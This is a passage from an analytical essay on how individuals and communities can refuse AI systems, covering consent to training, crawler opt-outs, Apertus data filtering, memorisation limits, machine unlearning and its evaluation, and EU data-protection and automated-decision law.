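For an individual, the two rights are compatible as long as governing remains optional. A person who has a power is normally free not to use it, just as a homeowner is free not to sell. The rights conflict if people must take part to be protected. If C's rules protected only the voices of members who attended meetings, the woman would have to give up either her time or her privacy.

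Collective ownership of data creates a deeper conflict. If A, B and C jointly own everything their members produce, a majority could decide to train on the woman's recording and, by that principle, would be using its own property. A large community could also describe C's songs as part of the region's shared heritage. People can agree that data are socially produced and still disagree about which society produced them. C has a far better claim to its songs than 1,000 people who happen to use the same model, and the woman has a better claim to her voice than C.

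The two rights also conflict over representation. Mushkani wants public AI systems to make minority perspectives visible, so that an average does not hide harm to a small group. Reporting results separately for C would help reveal that the clinic's model serves C badly, but C might not want anyone to study its members as a category. The clinic could keep the results unpublished and let a few people chosen by C check them. This would protect C's privacy, but outsiders could not verify what the checkers found.

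### When a community prefers not to be understood

This conflict is hardest in speech recognition. Most work on small languages treats a system's failure to understand their speakers as a harm. Cunningham and colleagues largely agree, noting that a service may not support Wolof, Igbo or Haitian Creole at all. But they also describe "productive non-recognition", in which a community prefers that a system not recognise or record certain speech because of cultural protocol, privacy or resistance to surveillance.

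Someone who sees a blank transcript may not be able to tell whether the company never tried to support C's language or C asked it not to transcribe it. The difference is who made the choice, so the operator needs a record of C's decision and a way for C to reverse it. Without that record, a company that had neglected the language could claim to be respecting C's wishes.

A system that is supposed to ignore funeral songs has to detect them, and its developers would normally need recordings of the songs to train the detector. C would then have to provide data in order to keep its data out. C's members could train the detector themselves, run it on their own machines and delete the sound immediately, but anyone who obtained the detector might learn something about the songs from what it blocked. Leaving microphones outside the funeral is simpler and more reliable.

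Refusing recognition for the whole language would protect more conversations but could do serious harm. An old man in C who speaks only C's language might telephone for an ambulance. If the emergency service relies on a speech system that excludes the language at C's request, he could die because of a decision he opposed. C could allow recognition for emergency calls and forbid it elsewhere, with no recordings kept. But a model that can transcribe his call can also transcribe a tapped telephone, and if its weights are public, C cannot prevent someone from using it that way.

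For that reason, a claim against the operator of the shared model cannot give C everything it wants. The police might train their own system on other recordings, and they may owe C no duty to stop. C's members would then have to rely on a liberty to make themselves hard to understand. Cunningham and colleagues suggest obfuscation as one form of refusal. Speakers might switch languages mid-sentence or use words that only their neighbours know. This protects them less reliably than an enforced duty, but it does not depend on the listener's cooperation.

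## Keeping data out of a model and taking it back

C's members can protect what they say from now on by speaking so that only neighbours understand, but this can't protect words recorded years ago. Suppose that in 2004 a linguist recorded the woman in C for a language course. She told a family story and sang one verse of a funeral song, and a university archive later put the sound file and a transcript on its website. If she refuses now, the effect depends on how far the recording has spread.

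### Consent to record and consent to train

If the archive holds the only copies, it can close the file and no model will learn from it. Refusing at this stage achieves everything she wants, but the archive may reply that she consented in 2004.

That consent covered a language course, and OpenCanada argues that consent to collect data is not consent to train a model on it. In 2004 the woman could picture students hearing her story in class and knowing who told it. A model trained on the recording could draw on her voice and phrasing to answer anyone, without naming her. A reasonable person might agree to the course but refuse the training.

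An archivist could object to a strict rule of fresh consent because archives exist for uses their depositors did not foresee, and historians quote old letters without tracing the writers' grandchildren. Many recorded speakers have died, so the rule could leave small languages out of models altogether. This is a good reason not to treat every old deposit as forbidden. But a historian can name the letter writer and remove the quotation from the next edition, while a developer cannot easily do either with a trained model. The objection is also weak when the speaker is alive and the archive has her address, since the archive can ask her far more easily than a company that copies billions of pages can.

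### Refusals that machines can read

Once the recording is on a public website, the woman depends on what the archive tells crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk. Since 1994, websites have done this with a text file called robots.txt. The archive could write:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /recordings/
```

This is a request to GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, to stay out of one folder. Crawlers that respect the file read it before copying anything, but the file cannot stop those that ignore it. The archive also has to name each crawler it wants to exclude or refuse them all, including those of ordinary search engines. The woman cannot edit the file herself, so if she wants privacy and the archive wants visitors, the file reflects only the archive's preference.

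The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, set up a working group in January 2025 to make such refusals more precise. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports that the group expected to finish by September but did not anticipate the response to its call for final comments. According to a later summary of the group's work, the call produced no consensus, and the chairs cut back the disputed terms.

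The result is a short draft by Keller and Thomson (2026), *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*. It has two categories, training and search, and a publisher can allow or disallow each. The archive could let people find the recording while refusing its use in training:

```
train-ai=n, search=y
```

The draft defines training as using material to change the learned parameters of a model that generates content. This excludes systems that only recognise voices and chatbots that look up the transcript while answering. If several people attach conflicting preferences to the same file, the most restrictive normally applies, though an agreement between the parties can override it. This rule could help the woman if archives let speakers attach their own preferences. If nobody has stated a preference, the result is "unknown", and the draft takes no position on what a developer should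 then do.

Keller and Thomson state that the standard would not ensure that anyone follows a preference. The version of 19 August 2026 also includes a warning that none of its contents reflect the group's consensus. The official page for Keller and Thomson's 2025 version had listed August 2026 as the target for submitting a finished standard.

### How Apertus filtered its training data

A refusal can still work after a crawler has copied the recording, if the developer checks for refusals before training. But most collections of web text combine copies made over many years, and a developer who respects robots.txt usually follows only the version that was in place when each copy was made. If the archive added a refusal in 2024, copies from 2015 would stay in the collection.

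The Swiss AI Initiative tried to correct this for Apertus. According to its technical report, the team ranked websites by how much text they contributed to two large collections, one English and one multilingual, and took the top million from each. It fetched the robots.txt files of those still reachable in January 2025. If a site blocked any of a dozen or so listed AI crawlers, the team removed the blocked content from every copy made between 2013 and 2024.

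Treating a block on any listed crawler as a refusal made a large difference. Among the English documents the team removed, 82 per cent came from sites that blocked GPTBot, but only 6 per cent from sites that blocked Ai2's crawler. Few website owners think to name a Swiss university project, so a developer that honoured only refusals naming its own crawler could ignore nearly every refusal. The filter removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the multilingual ones.

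It was still an opt-out system. If the team had no robots.txt file for a site, it treated the text as usable. The team didn't check sites outside the top million in each list, and a small archive or C's own website could easily be one of them. Such a site might have blocked the original crawler from the start, but the team would have missed a later refusal.

Apertus 1.5 reuses the list of refusals from January 2025, although its training data run to 28 April 2026, according to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). An archive that changed its settings in mid-2025 would not appear on that list. The new version was also trained on audio, including a collection drawn from audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube. The summary mentions robots.txt filtering for the text and image data, but not for the audio. The only protection for the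 woman's voice may therefore be the licence that the collection's compilers relied on.

Copies on other websites are a further problem. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, searched a filtered collection for documents that shared a run of 50 words or word pieces with articles on the *New York Times* website, which had opted out. Filtering reduced the share of such documents only from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent, and many of the remaining matches came from other sites that had republished the articles. Similarly, if a blogger has copied the archive's transcript, the archive's refusal does not cover that copy.

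Respecting refusals seems to reduce a model's general ability very little. Fan and colleagues trained two models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained with the refused text averaged 42.5 on tests of general knowledge, and the one trained without it averaged 42.8, a difference too small to mean much. Also removing text from 1,158 news publishers gave an average of 42.6. The models trained without refused text did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims designed to mislead them. A separate test showed a noticeable loss in medicine, where major publishers have opted out. These were small models, and the result could change if many more sites refuse, but it is evidence against the claim that developers can't build capable models while respecting opt-outs.

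### Limiting what a model memorises

If the transcript passes every filter, the developer can still make the model less likely to recite it. Apertus uses a method called Goldfish loss, which leaves out some tokens when calculating the model's prediction error:

L = −(1/|G|) Σ G_i log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

Here x_i is the i-th token, and P is the probability the model gave it based on the earlier ones. G_i is 1 if the token counts and 0 if it does not, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. About one token in 50 does not count, so the model is never trained to predict it. When the model reaches that token while reciting the text, it has to guess, and a wrong guess tends to make the rest of the recitation differ from the original.

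A model trained twice on the same passage, with different gaps each time, could learn the whole text. The program therefore calculates the gaps from the surrounding 50 tokens, so exact copies have identical gaps. The Swiss AI Initiative planted passages from old books in the training data and reports that the method suppressed word-for-word recall even of passages that appeared 128 times.

A verse is a difficult case for this method. It may be shorter than 50 tokens and so might contain no gap. If two transcripts spell the words differently, their gaps could also fall in different places, and the model could learn from each the words hidden in the other. Even when the method works perfectly, it only prevents recitation. The model could still learn and explain what the song is about and when C sings it, which C may mind just as much.

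### Retraining and exact unlearning

The only way to remove a recording from a trained model that needs no further proof is to delete the recording and train again from the beginning. Training the 70-billion-weight Apertus took about 6.74 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which would take about 48 days on 4,096 processors if each managed 400 trillion operations a second. Nobody will retrain a model for one verse, but a developer can leave the verse out of the next version, so a person who refuses after training may still be protected in future models.

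Exact unlearning aims for the same certainty with less work. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known method. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a model on each, and combines the models' answers. Each part is further divided into slices, and the developer saves a copy of that part's model before adding each new slice. To remove the recording, the developer returns to the copy saved just before the recording's slice was added and retrains from there without it.

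With S parts, R slices in each, and one pass through the data, a single removal requires on average this share of the original training:

(R + 1) / (2RS)

With ten parts of ten slices each, that is 5.5 per cent. Requests from many people quickly reduce the saving, because k requests scattered at random affect on average this many parts:

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

Twenty requests would affect almost nine of the ten parts. Each model also learns from only a tenth of the data, which is a serious handicap for a language model. The method works better if the developer plans for withdrawals like the woman's before training begins, by identifying the material people may withdraw and keeping it together, as FlexOlmo does with its removable modules.

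### Tests of approximate unlearning

When the recording's influence is spread through an ordinary model, developers can try approximate unlearning. They train the finished model a little further, so that it gets worse at predicting the unwanted text while staying good at everything else. A simple version minimises:

L(text to keep) − λ L(text to forget)

L is again the prediction error, and λ controls how strongly the method pushes the model to forget the text. If λ is too small, the model retains the text, and if it is too large, the whole model deteriorates. Because this method changes the model's behaviour without repeating its training, the developer has to test whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped showing it.

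*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested this using facts about invented authors, which researchers can teach a model and then try to remove. Several unlearning methods appeared to work when testers asked about the facts directly. When testers rephrased their requests strategically, they recovered an average of 72.8 to 84.3 per cent of the information, depending on the method. They recovered 87.5 per cent from the model that had not unlearned anything, so even the best method reduced recovery by only about a sixth. These figures are approximate because testers used a model to score how much each answer revealed.

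Another kind of test briefly trains the model again and checks whether the knowledge returns. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) did this with versions of four models. In 16 versions, accuracy on the supposedly forgotten subject rose by more than five percentage points. On three of the four models, the most knowledge returned with the methods that had looked best before the extra training.

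Unlearning has not necessarily worked if a model recovers little of the forgotten subject after retraining, either, because the method may have broken the model. On one model, the crudest method had lowered general accuracy to 26.3 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Retraining raised general accuracy to 54.5 per cent and accuracy on the forgotten subject by 16.5 points. On another model, three broken versions stayed broken after retraining and regained at most 1.2 points.

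The newest methods score better on direct questions. In *BLADE* (2026), a judge model scored how much forgotten information the answers leaked (lower is better). In one test, the new method scored 0.01, the next best 0.615, and the others 1.23 or more. But the top two methods still did worse when the testers trained the tested model again on the forgotten text.

If a model is retrained on the text it was supposed to forget and then recalls it, it may simply have learned it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining models on some of the forgotten facts and testing them on other, unrelated ones. The models regained 88 per cent of their original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The methods they tested are now two years old,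 but a community should ask for this kind of test before it accepts that a developer has removed something.

Approximate unlearning could make a curious pupil less likely to come across the woman's verse, but nobody should promise her that it has removed the verse from the model.

### After release

While the model runs only on the communities' own server, the operator can block answers about the recording and replace the model later. Once the operator has published the weights, it cannot recall them, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model to undo the unlearning. C should therefore insist on settling objections before release, because afterwards no single operator can change the model for every user.

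The Apertus team offers a partial remedy. Under the Swiss AI Initiative's use policy, people can ask the team to delete personal data, and the team publishes a file that users can download to filter the model's output. The file contains hashes, which are strings computed from the original text that do not reveal it directly. The policy strongly advises users to apply the latest file every six months.

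This is a sensible way to pass on a request without publishing the details someone wants removed. But an ordinary hash matches only identical text, so the filter could miss a new spelling or a translation. It also depends on every user choosing to apply it. The Swiss team acknowledges in its technical report that output filters leave the memorised information in the weights. By this stage, the woman can reduce how often people encounter her words but cannot take them back.

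### The law in the European Union

If C lives in the European Union, two laws may support her refusal. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, which is widely understood to include collecting training data. Article 4(3) lets rightsholders reserve their works against this, and for material on the public web they should do so in a machine-readable way. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations.

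Courts are still deciding what counts as machine-readable. In December 2025, Hamburg's higher regional court found that a photo agency's reservation in ordinary English did not qualify, given the technology available in 2021. The archive would be wise to use robots.txt as well as a sentence on its website. Article 3 allows universities and museums to mine works for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out of that.

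Only a rights holder can make the reservation, and a traditional song may have no known author, or one who died so long ago that the copyright has expired. The woman may have a performer's right in her own singing, and the university may have a right in the recording because it produced it. C as a community has neither right. If the woman had signed her right over to the university, it could therefore license the recording for training even if everyone in C objected.

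Copyright might also apply to the trained model. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case about nine well-known German songs. The court held that lyrics a model has memorised are copies within its weights and that the mining exception does not cover them. A week earlier, the High Court in London had found that an image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures. The Munich decision is a first-instance ruling, and it helps songwriters and their publishers. A model could memorise C's funeral songs just as easily, but nobody could bring such a case for them.

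The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects living people who can be identified from data, whether or not they own anything. Companies often rely on their "legitimate interests" to train on personal data without consent. Under Article 21, a person can object for reasons relating to their own situation, and the company must stop unless it shows compelling reasons to continue. Under Article 17, they can then demand erasure. There are exceptions, including for public archives and research if erasure would seriously impair their work.

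It is disputed whether the right to erasure applies to a model's weights. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that national regulators, which it brings together, must decide case by case whether a model contains personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. Recovery tests may therefore matter legally as well as technically. If a tester can recover the woman's story after unlearning, the developer will struggle to argue that the model holds nothing about her.

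The best-known ruling on AI training came from Cologne's higher regional court on 23 May 2025. A consumer association had asked the court to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. The court refused, accepting that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, partly because users could object or make their posts private. The ruling was based on a preliminary examination in an urgent case and does not settle the law for the whole EU.

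The ruling leaves a gap for people who appear in someone else's posts. Suppose the woman's cousin had publicly posted a funeral video that revealed the family's religion. The GDPR gives such information special protection, but in the court's view the ban applies to third parties only once they ask for removal, so the woman would first have to know that the video existed.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on AI training. A new Article 88c would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests. It would also give people an unconditional right to object, so the woman could refuse before training without explaining her situation. Another change would weaken the right to removal after training. If some sensitive data remained in a model despite efforts to exclude them, and removing them took disproportionate effort, the developer could leave them in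 but would have to prevent them from appearing in answers. The proposal is not yet law, so Articles 17 and 21 still apply as they stand.

| Rule | Who can use it | Where it fails for the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright reservation, Article 4(3) | Authors, performers, record producers and other rightsholders | C owns no right in a traditional song; research bodies are exempt |
| Right to object, Article 21 | The living person the data are about | She must know about the use, and the company may show compelling reasons |
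| Right to erasure, Article 17 | The same person | Its reach into trained weights is disputed |
| Proposed Article 88c | The same person | It is not in force, and an objection after training meets the same technical limits |

None of these rules gives C a claim of its own. An association can sometimes sue on behalf of individuals, as in Cologne, but it enforces their rights. If the woman agrees to a company using her part of the recording, the elders cannot object under the GDPR, even though the song concerns all of them. After she dies, the GDPR no longer protects her part, although national law may. A community that wants such a power has to get it by contract or from other law, and then decide who may exercise it.

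### What other people's data reveal

A model can still learn about the woman from data about people who resemble her, even if the archive closes the file in time, no copies exist, and she has never given data to anyone.

In an invented example, 60 of C's 100 members share their health records with the clinic's model, and 30 of those 60 carry a gene that raises the risk of heart disease. In A and B, 2 per cent carry it. Before C's members contributed, the model would have estimated the woman's chance of carrying the gene at about 2 per cent. If it can now infer from her surname or way of speaking that she belongs to C, its estimate rises to 50 per cent.

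Withdrawing her own data would hardly change this. If she had contributed a record showing that she did not carry the gene, the model's data would have included 30 carriers among 61 people, or 49.2 per cent. Perfect unlearning would return this to 30 out of 60, raising the model's estimate for people like her by less than one percentage point. Differentially private training does not help either, because it limits only the effect of her own record, and this inference does not depend on her record.

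A few members' records may be enough to estimate how common the gene is in the whole community. If 15 randomly chosen members shared their records and about half carried the gene, the estimate would be near 50 per cent, though it could be off by about 25 points. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few people who agree can reveal things about the many who did not.

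Language models can similarly infer personal details from ordinary writing. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave models comments by Reddit users and asked them to infer details such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. It had learned from other people's text how such details show in the way someone writes, so it did not need to have memorised anything about those users.

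The clinic's inference might help the woman by prompting a doctor to offer her a test, but an insurer might use the same estimate to charge her more. This is a reason to regulate how people use inferences instead of trying to prevent all of them. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 does this for genetic information. It bars health insurers and most employers from using genetic information against people, including their relatives' test results. This means they can't use a man's test results against his sister, even if she was never tested. The Act does not cover life insurance.

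*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) proposes a more general remedy for inferences that could seriously harm someone and are hard to verify. An organisation would have to justify in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why it needs the inference and how reliable its method is. The person the inference is about could challenge the result afterwards. This would work well against an insurer that has to give reasons, but less well against a neighbour who asks a chatbot about that person.

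Viljoen argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that individual control cannot solve the problem, because one person's data always affect others. She wants democratic institutions to decide which uses of data serve everyone concerned. This addresses the cause more directly than the other remedies. In C's case, however, such an institution might have to stop 60 willing people from sharing their own health records to protect 40 who would rather stay unknown.

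## Refusing to use the system or to be judged by it

Even if the woman in C never uses the shared model, the clinic can use it to estimate her risk of heart disease. People who refuse to use a system can still be judged by it, and this distinction matters most when a public office adopts the system.

Suppose the district office that serves A, B and C does so in early 2027. Applicants for hardship payments can type their details into a chatbot, and the model then recommends whether to pay. The model also tutors pupils in the schools and suggests who should repeat a year, and it answers questions about symptoms on the health line.

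The woman applies for a hardship payment on paper. If a clerk scans her form into the model and signs whatever it recommends, she is still judged by the model even though she avoided the chatbot. Her neighbour is glad of the chatbot's help with the form but would like a person to decide.

| | The model recommends the outcome | A caseworker decides without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Applies through the chatbot | Most applicants | The neighbour |
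| Applies on paper | The woman, if a clerk scans her form | The woman, if the office honours both refusals |

Even if the office honours both refusals, the model can still affect her. If the budget is fixed and the office pays applicants in the order it finishes their applications, the chatbot's users may use up the money before a caseworker reaches her form. She can reasonably demand that her case be handled without the model, but nobody can promise that its use in other cases won't affect her.

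### Three tests of a real exit

An office can keep a paper form and still make refusal pointless. An exit is real only if it passes three tests:

1. **An alternative exists.** She can get the same payment, school place or advice without the model, at every stage from application to appeal.
2. **It is not much worse.** The office sets a limit in advance, for example that paper applications take at most a quarter longer and that caseworkers make no more mistakes than the model.
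3. **Choosing it brings no penalty.** Nobody charges her more, cuts her payment or treats her file as suspicious because she refused.

A long queue caused by a shortage of caseworkers fails the second test. A rule that sends paper applicants to the back of the queue fails the third, even if it delays them by only a day. Fees are harder to classify. A charge of 20 dollars may only cover the cost of handling paper, but it works as a penalty for someone applying for a hardship payment who can't afford it.

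How much worse the alternative to the AI system can acceptably be depends on the service. A half-hour wait for a nurse is acceptable for a rash but dangerous for chest pain. A pupil who declines the AI tutor can wait until the next lesson to get exercises from a teacher, but the exercises need to cover the same syllabus.

### Decisions made solely by machines

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, lists three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or affect the person significantly. Refusing a hardship payment clearly meets the first and last conditions, and making a pupil repeat a year probably does too. Tutoring and general health advice usually involve no such decision, so Article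 22 does not help people who want to avoid them.

An office might try to escape the rule by having a clerk sign every recommendation. The leading case on this tactic is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

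The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this argument. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score automatically and lenders rely heavily on it, as Boardman and Lölfing explain in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*. A clerk's signature therefore gives the district office weak protection if its clerks almost always follow the model. The organisation that runs the shared model might also count as a decision-maker alongside the office. That is an inference from a case about two companies, and the ruling does not set a percentage at which reliance becomes too heavy.

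According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to invoke it. Scholars had disagreed about this, as Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) show in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*. Like opt-in, the court's reading protects an applicant who has never heard of the model and would not know to object.

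Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 22 does not guarantee these rights when a law authorises the decision, so whether the person has them depends on the safeguards in that law. The GDPR's preamble mentions human intervention for all three exceptions, but it is not binding in the way an article is.

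This is a serious gap, because a public office would normally rely on a law. The woman could go to another lender, but she cannot apply to another state for her hardship payment. The rules are somewhat stricter for sensitive information such as health data. An office can use it in these decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The requirement for consent includes part of the third test. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, and under its preamble it is not free if the person cannot refuse without being worse off for it. If the office paid chatbot users sooner as a reward for agreeing to automation, it would struggle to show that they had consented freely.

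Lawmakers are loosening the rule in some places. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. In the United Kingdom, Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22, as EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. The new articles allow most automated decisions as long as people can get an explanation, challenge the result and reach a human.

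### A right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act offers a weaker protection that covers more decisions. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, lets a person ask the organisation using a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* (2025) points out that the right still applies when a person makes the final decision using the system's output.

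The right applies to the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and systems that evaluate pupils or decide what level of education they receive. It does not include chatbots that only give general health advice.

An operator can also argue that its system is exempt from the list, for instance because it only prepares a human's assessment. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, warns that people affected by such a system would lose the right to an explanation. The danger is smaller for hardship payments, because the exemptions do not cover systems that profile people, and a model that assesses someone's finances would normally profile that person.

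It is uncertain when the right begins. In 2025 Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) gave the date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postpones the rules for systems on the Annex III list, including the rules that classify them as high-risk, to 2 December 2027. The amendment did not change the start date of the chapter containing Article 86. The woman could therefore argue that she already has the right, while the office could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

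Public offices may have even longer to comply. The Act's high-risk duties generally do not apply to a system in use before December 2027 unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) puts their deadline in August 2030. The district office, which started using its system in early 2027, could have more than three years.

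An explanation can show whether people are really free to opt out, although it does not let anyone refuse the model. If the office admits that the model counted the lack of an online account as a sign of fraud, the woman has evidence that it penalised her for staying offline.

### Life offline in Geneva and Neuchâtel

Two Swiss cantons have put a right to stay offline in their constitutions. In June 2023, 94.21 per cent of Geneva's voters approved an article on digital integrity, according to Lozano of the Edgelands Institute. Neuchâtel followed in November 2024 with more than 90 per cent in favour, according to Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right*. Parties in both cantons were almost unanimous in their support.

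The Grand Conseil de Genève's *Loi constitutionnelle modifiant la constitution de la République et canton de Genève* (2022) lists "le droit à une vie hors ligne", the right to an offline life, alongside protection from the misuse of data and a right to be forgotten. It does not define an offline life. Swissinfo explains the right as a guarantee that state services can never become entirely digital. On that reading, a single counter with short opening hours and long queues would satisfy it.

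So far the article seems to have changed little in practice. Alexander Barclay, Geneva's delegate for digital policy, told Swissinfo that it brought together existing laws, including a directive that already required public services to be available both online and offline. He expects judges to work out its meaning as cases arise, and prefers a broad text because technology changes quickly. In December 2024, deputies in Strasbourg approved a motion directly inspired by the Swiss articles.

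Officials can withdraw a directive, but only another popular vote can remove an article from a cantonal constitution. In Hohfeld's terms, the article gave residents an immunity on top of a claim they already had. Critics ask why a constitution should repeat what the law already provides. Damien Cottier, a member of the federal parliament, which rejected a national version in 2023, called such a right "more symbolic than useful". He is right that a constitutional article does not by itself open any service counters.

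The right to live offline does not stop a clerk from scanning a paper form into the model. A popular initiative in Zurich tried to address this by listing a right not to be judged by a machine separately from the right to an offline life, according to the text published by the cantonal parliament, the Kantonsrat Zürich. The parliament's debate record shows that the canton's government opposed the initiative, arguing that existing rights were sufficient and that only the federation could regulate relations between private parties. If the government was right about the federation's authority, no cantonal article could help the woman refuse when her employer expects her to draft letters with the model.

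Courts have required alternatives to online systems without relying on a new constitutional right. In June 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that the state could require online applications for residence permits only if it helped people who had difficulty and offered another way to apply to those who still could not manage. The ruling protects people who cannot use the website, but not necessarily those who can and prefer not to.

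The German campaign group Digitalcourage wants to protect both. According to Swissinfo, about 40,000 people had signed its petition for a constitutional ban on disadvantaging people in public services because they do not use a particular device or platform. The petition's wording comes closest to the third test because it concerns what happens to people after they refuse.

| Protection | Does an alternative exist? | Is it not much worse? | Is refusing free of penalty? |
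|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human decision, unless an exception applies | No standard | Only where the office relies on consent |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No, only an explanation | No standard | No, but the explanation may reveal a penalty |
| Geneva and Neuchâtel | Yes, for state services | No standard so far | No express rule |
| Zurich initiative | Yes, including a decision without a machine | No express rule | No express rule |
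| Digitalcourage's proposal | Only indirectly | Partly, if a bad service counts as a disadvantage | Yes |

### What a human alternative costs

Hardly anyone seems to have measured how long people who decline a digital public service wait, how often they succeed or how many give up. Most existing figures concern people who struggle online. In a 2018 survey for Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, only 54 per cent of people claiming Universal Credit, a benefit designed for online claims, registered without help. This suggests that many people need another route for practical reasons, but it does not show how well such a route serves those who choose it. The Swiss votes do not show this either, because a person can vote for an offline right and never use it.

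Without such evidence, opponents of a broad guarantee can still reasonably object to its cost. Zurich's authorities warned that they would have to build costly parallel structures to keep services available both online and offline. If a caseworker needs two hours to decide an application by hand and half an hour with the model's help, a thousand applications take 500 hours with the model. If 50 people refuse it, the total rises to 575 hours, or 15 per cent more. If a third refuse, the total is 1,000 hours, twice as many as when nobody refuses.

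The cost therefore depends heavily on how many people refuse. More than a third of BizChat's users declined to share their data, but they lost nothing by declining. Far fewer applicants would probably refuse if refusing meant filling in a paper form.

Fixed costs, by contrast, rise per visit as fewer people use the service. A counter that costs 60,000 dollars a year works out to 100 dollars per visit with 600 visits, and 1,000 dollars with only 60. As more people move online, serving the few who remain becomes an obvious target for savings, even though the counter costs no more than before.

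The cost per visit overstates the cost of refusal, though, because the same counter also serves people who cannot use the chatbot and keeps the office open if the model fails or a supplier withdraws it. The office also needs staff who can decide cases without the model, or nobody will be able to tell when it is wrong. Even the Zurich branch of the Green Liberals (GLP Kanton Zürich), a party that wants a "digital first" administration, insists in its *Gegenvorschlag zur Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2025) that people must always have analogue access to state services.

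Delay is a more serious objection to the right to refuse when applicants need money for food. If the model's recommendation comes in two days and a caseworker's decision takes twenty, people who refuse the model could be harmed by the wait. The extra hours caseworkers spend on their cases could also delay everyone else. The office could make a provisional payment to anyone whose case passes a deadline, whichever route they chose. Recovering mistaken payments would cost money, but people would not have to go back to the chatbot to avoid the delay.

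The two routes may also reach different decisions. Caseworkers could be harsher than the model, or confident applicants could learn that a sympathetic official approves more claims and choose the human route for that reason. Publishing approval rates for each route would help, but a simple comparison can mislead. People with complicated lives may prefer a caseworker, so a lower approval rate might reflect harder cases. If only 40 people apply on paper and 80 per cent succeed, chance alone could move that figure by about 12 points either way.

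A better check is to take a random sample of applications, with the applicants' agreement, and have both the model and a caseworker decide each one before telling anyone the result. The office could then have a third person examine the cases where the two decisions differ.

These objections are better reasons to limit the guarantee than to reject it. The guarantee matters most for benefits, compulsory schooling and urgent care, where people cannot go elsewhere and a refusal can change their lives. A school's optional homework helper does not need a full parallel service, as long as pupils who don't use it are taught and marked in the same way as the others.

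### Leaving with one's history

Someone who leaves a system they rely on can lose the history they have built up with it. Suppose the neighbour has used the shared model for two years, and it has a record of how he likes his letters written, what he has asked about his health and which of its mistakes he has corrected. Without that record, another model may be much worse for him even if it is better for most people. Portability is the ability to take this history along when leaving, and Stanger compares it to keeping a phone number when changing carriers.

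In her view, her other three principles are good governance, but they become rights only when people can leave. She uses "citizen" for someone who can leave and "subject" for someone who cannot. Her reasoning is persuasive for a commercial assistant, because a company that breaks a privacy promise has little to fear from users who would lose two years of work by switching to a competitor.

But being able to leave is not enough to create a right, and a right can exist without it. OQ could not remove herself from SCHUFA's files, but she gained a rule that a court would enforce. A citizen who cannot afford to emigrate still has the right to vote. Leaving also requires somewhere to go. Every phone carrier can connect a transferred number, but a chat history is useful only if another model can read it and answer well enough. Stanger's federation of local models would provide more places to go,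 but it does not exist yet.

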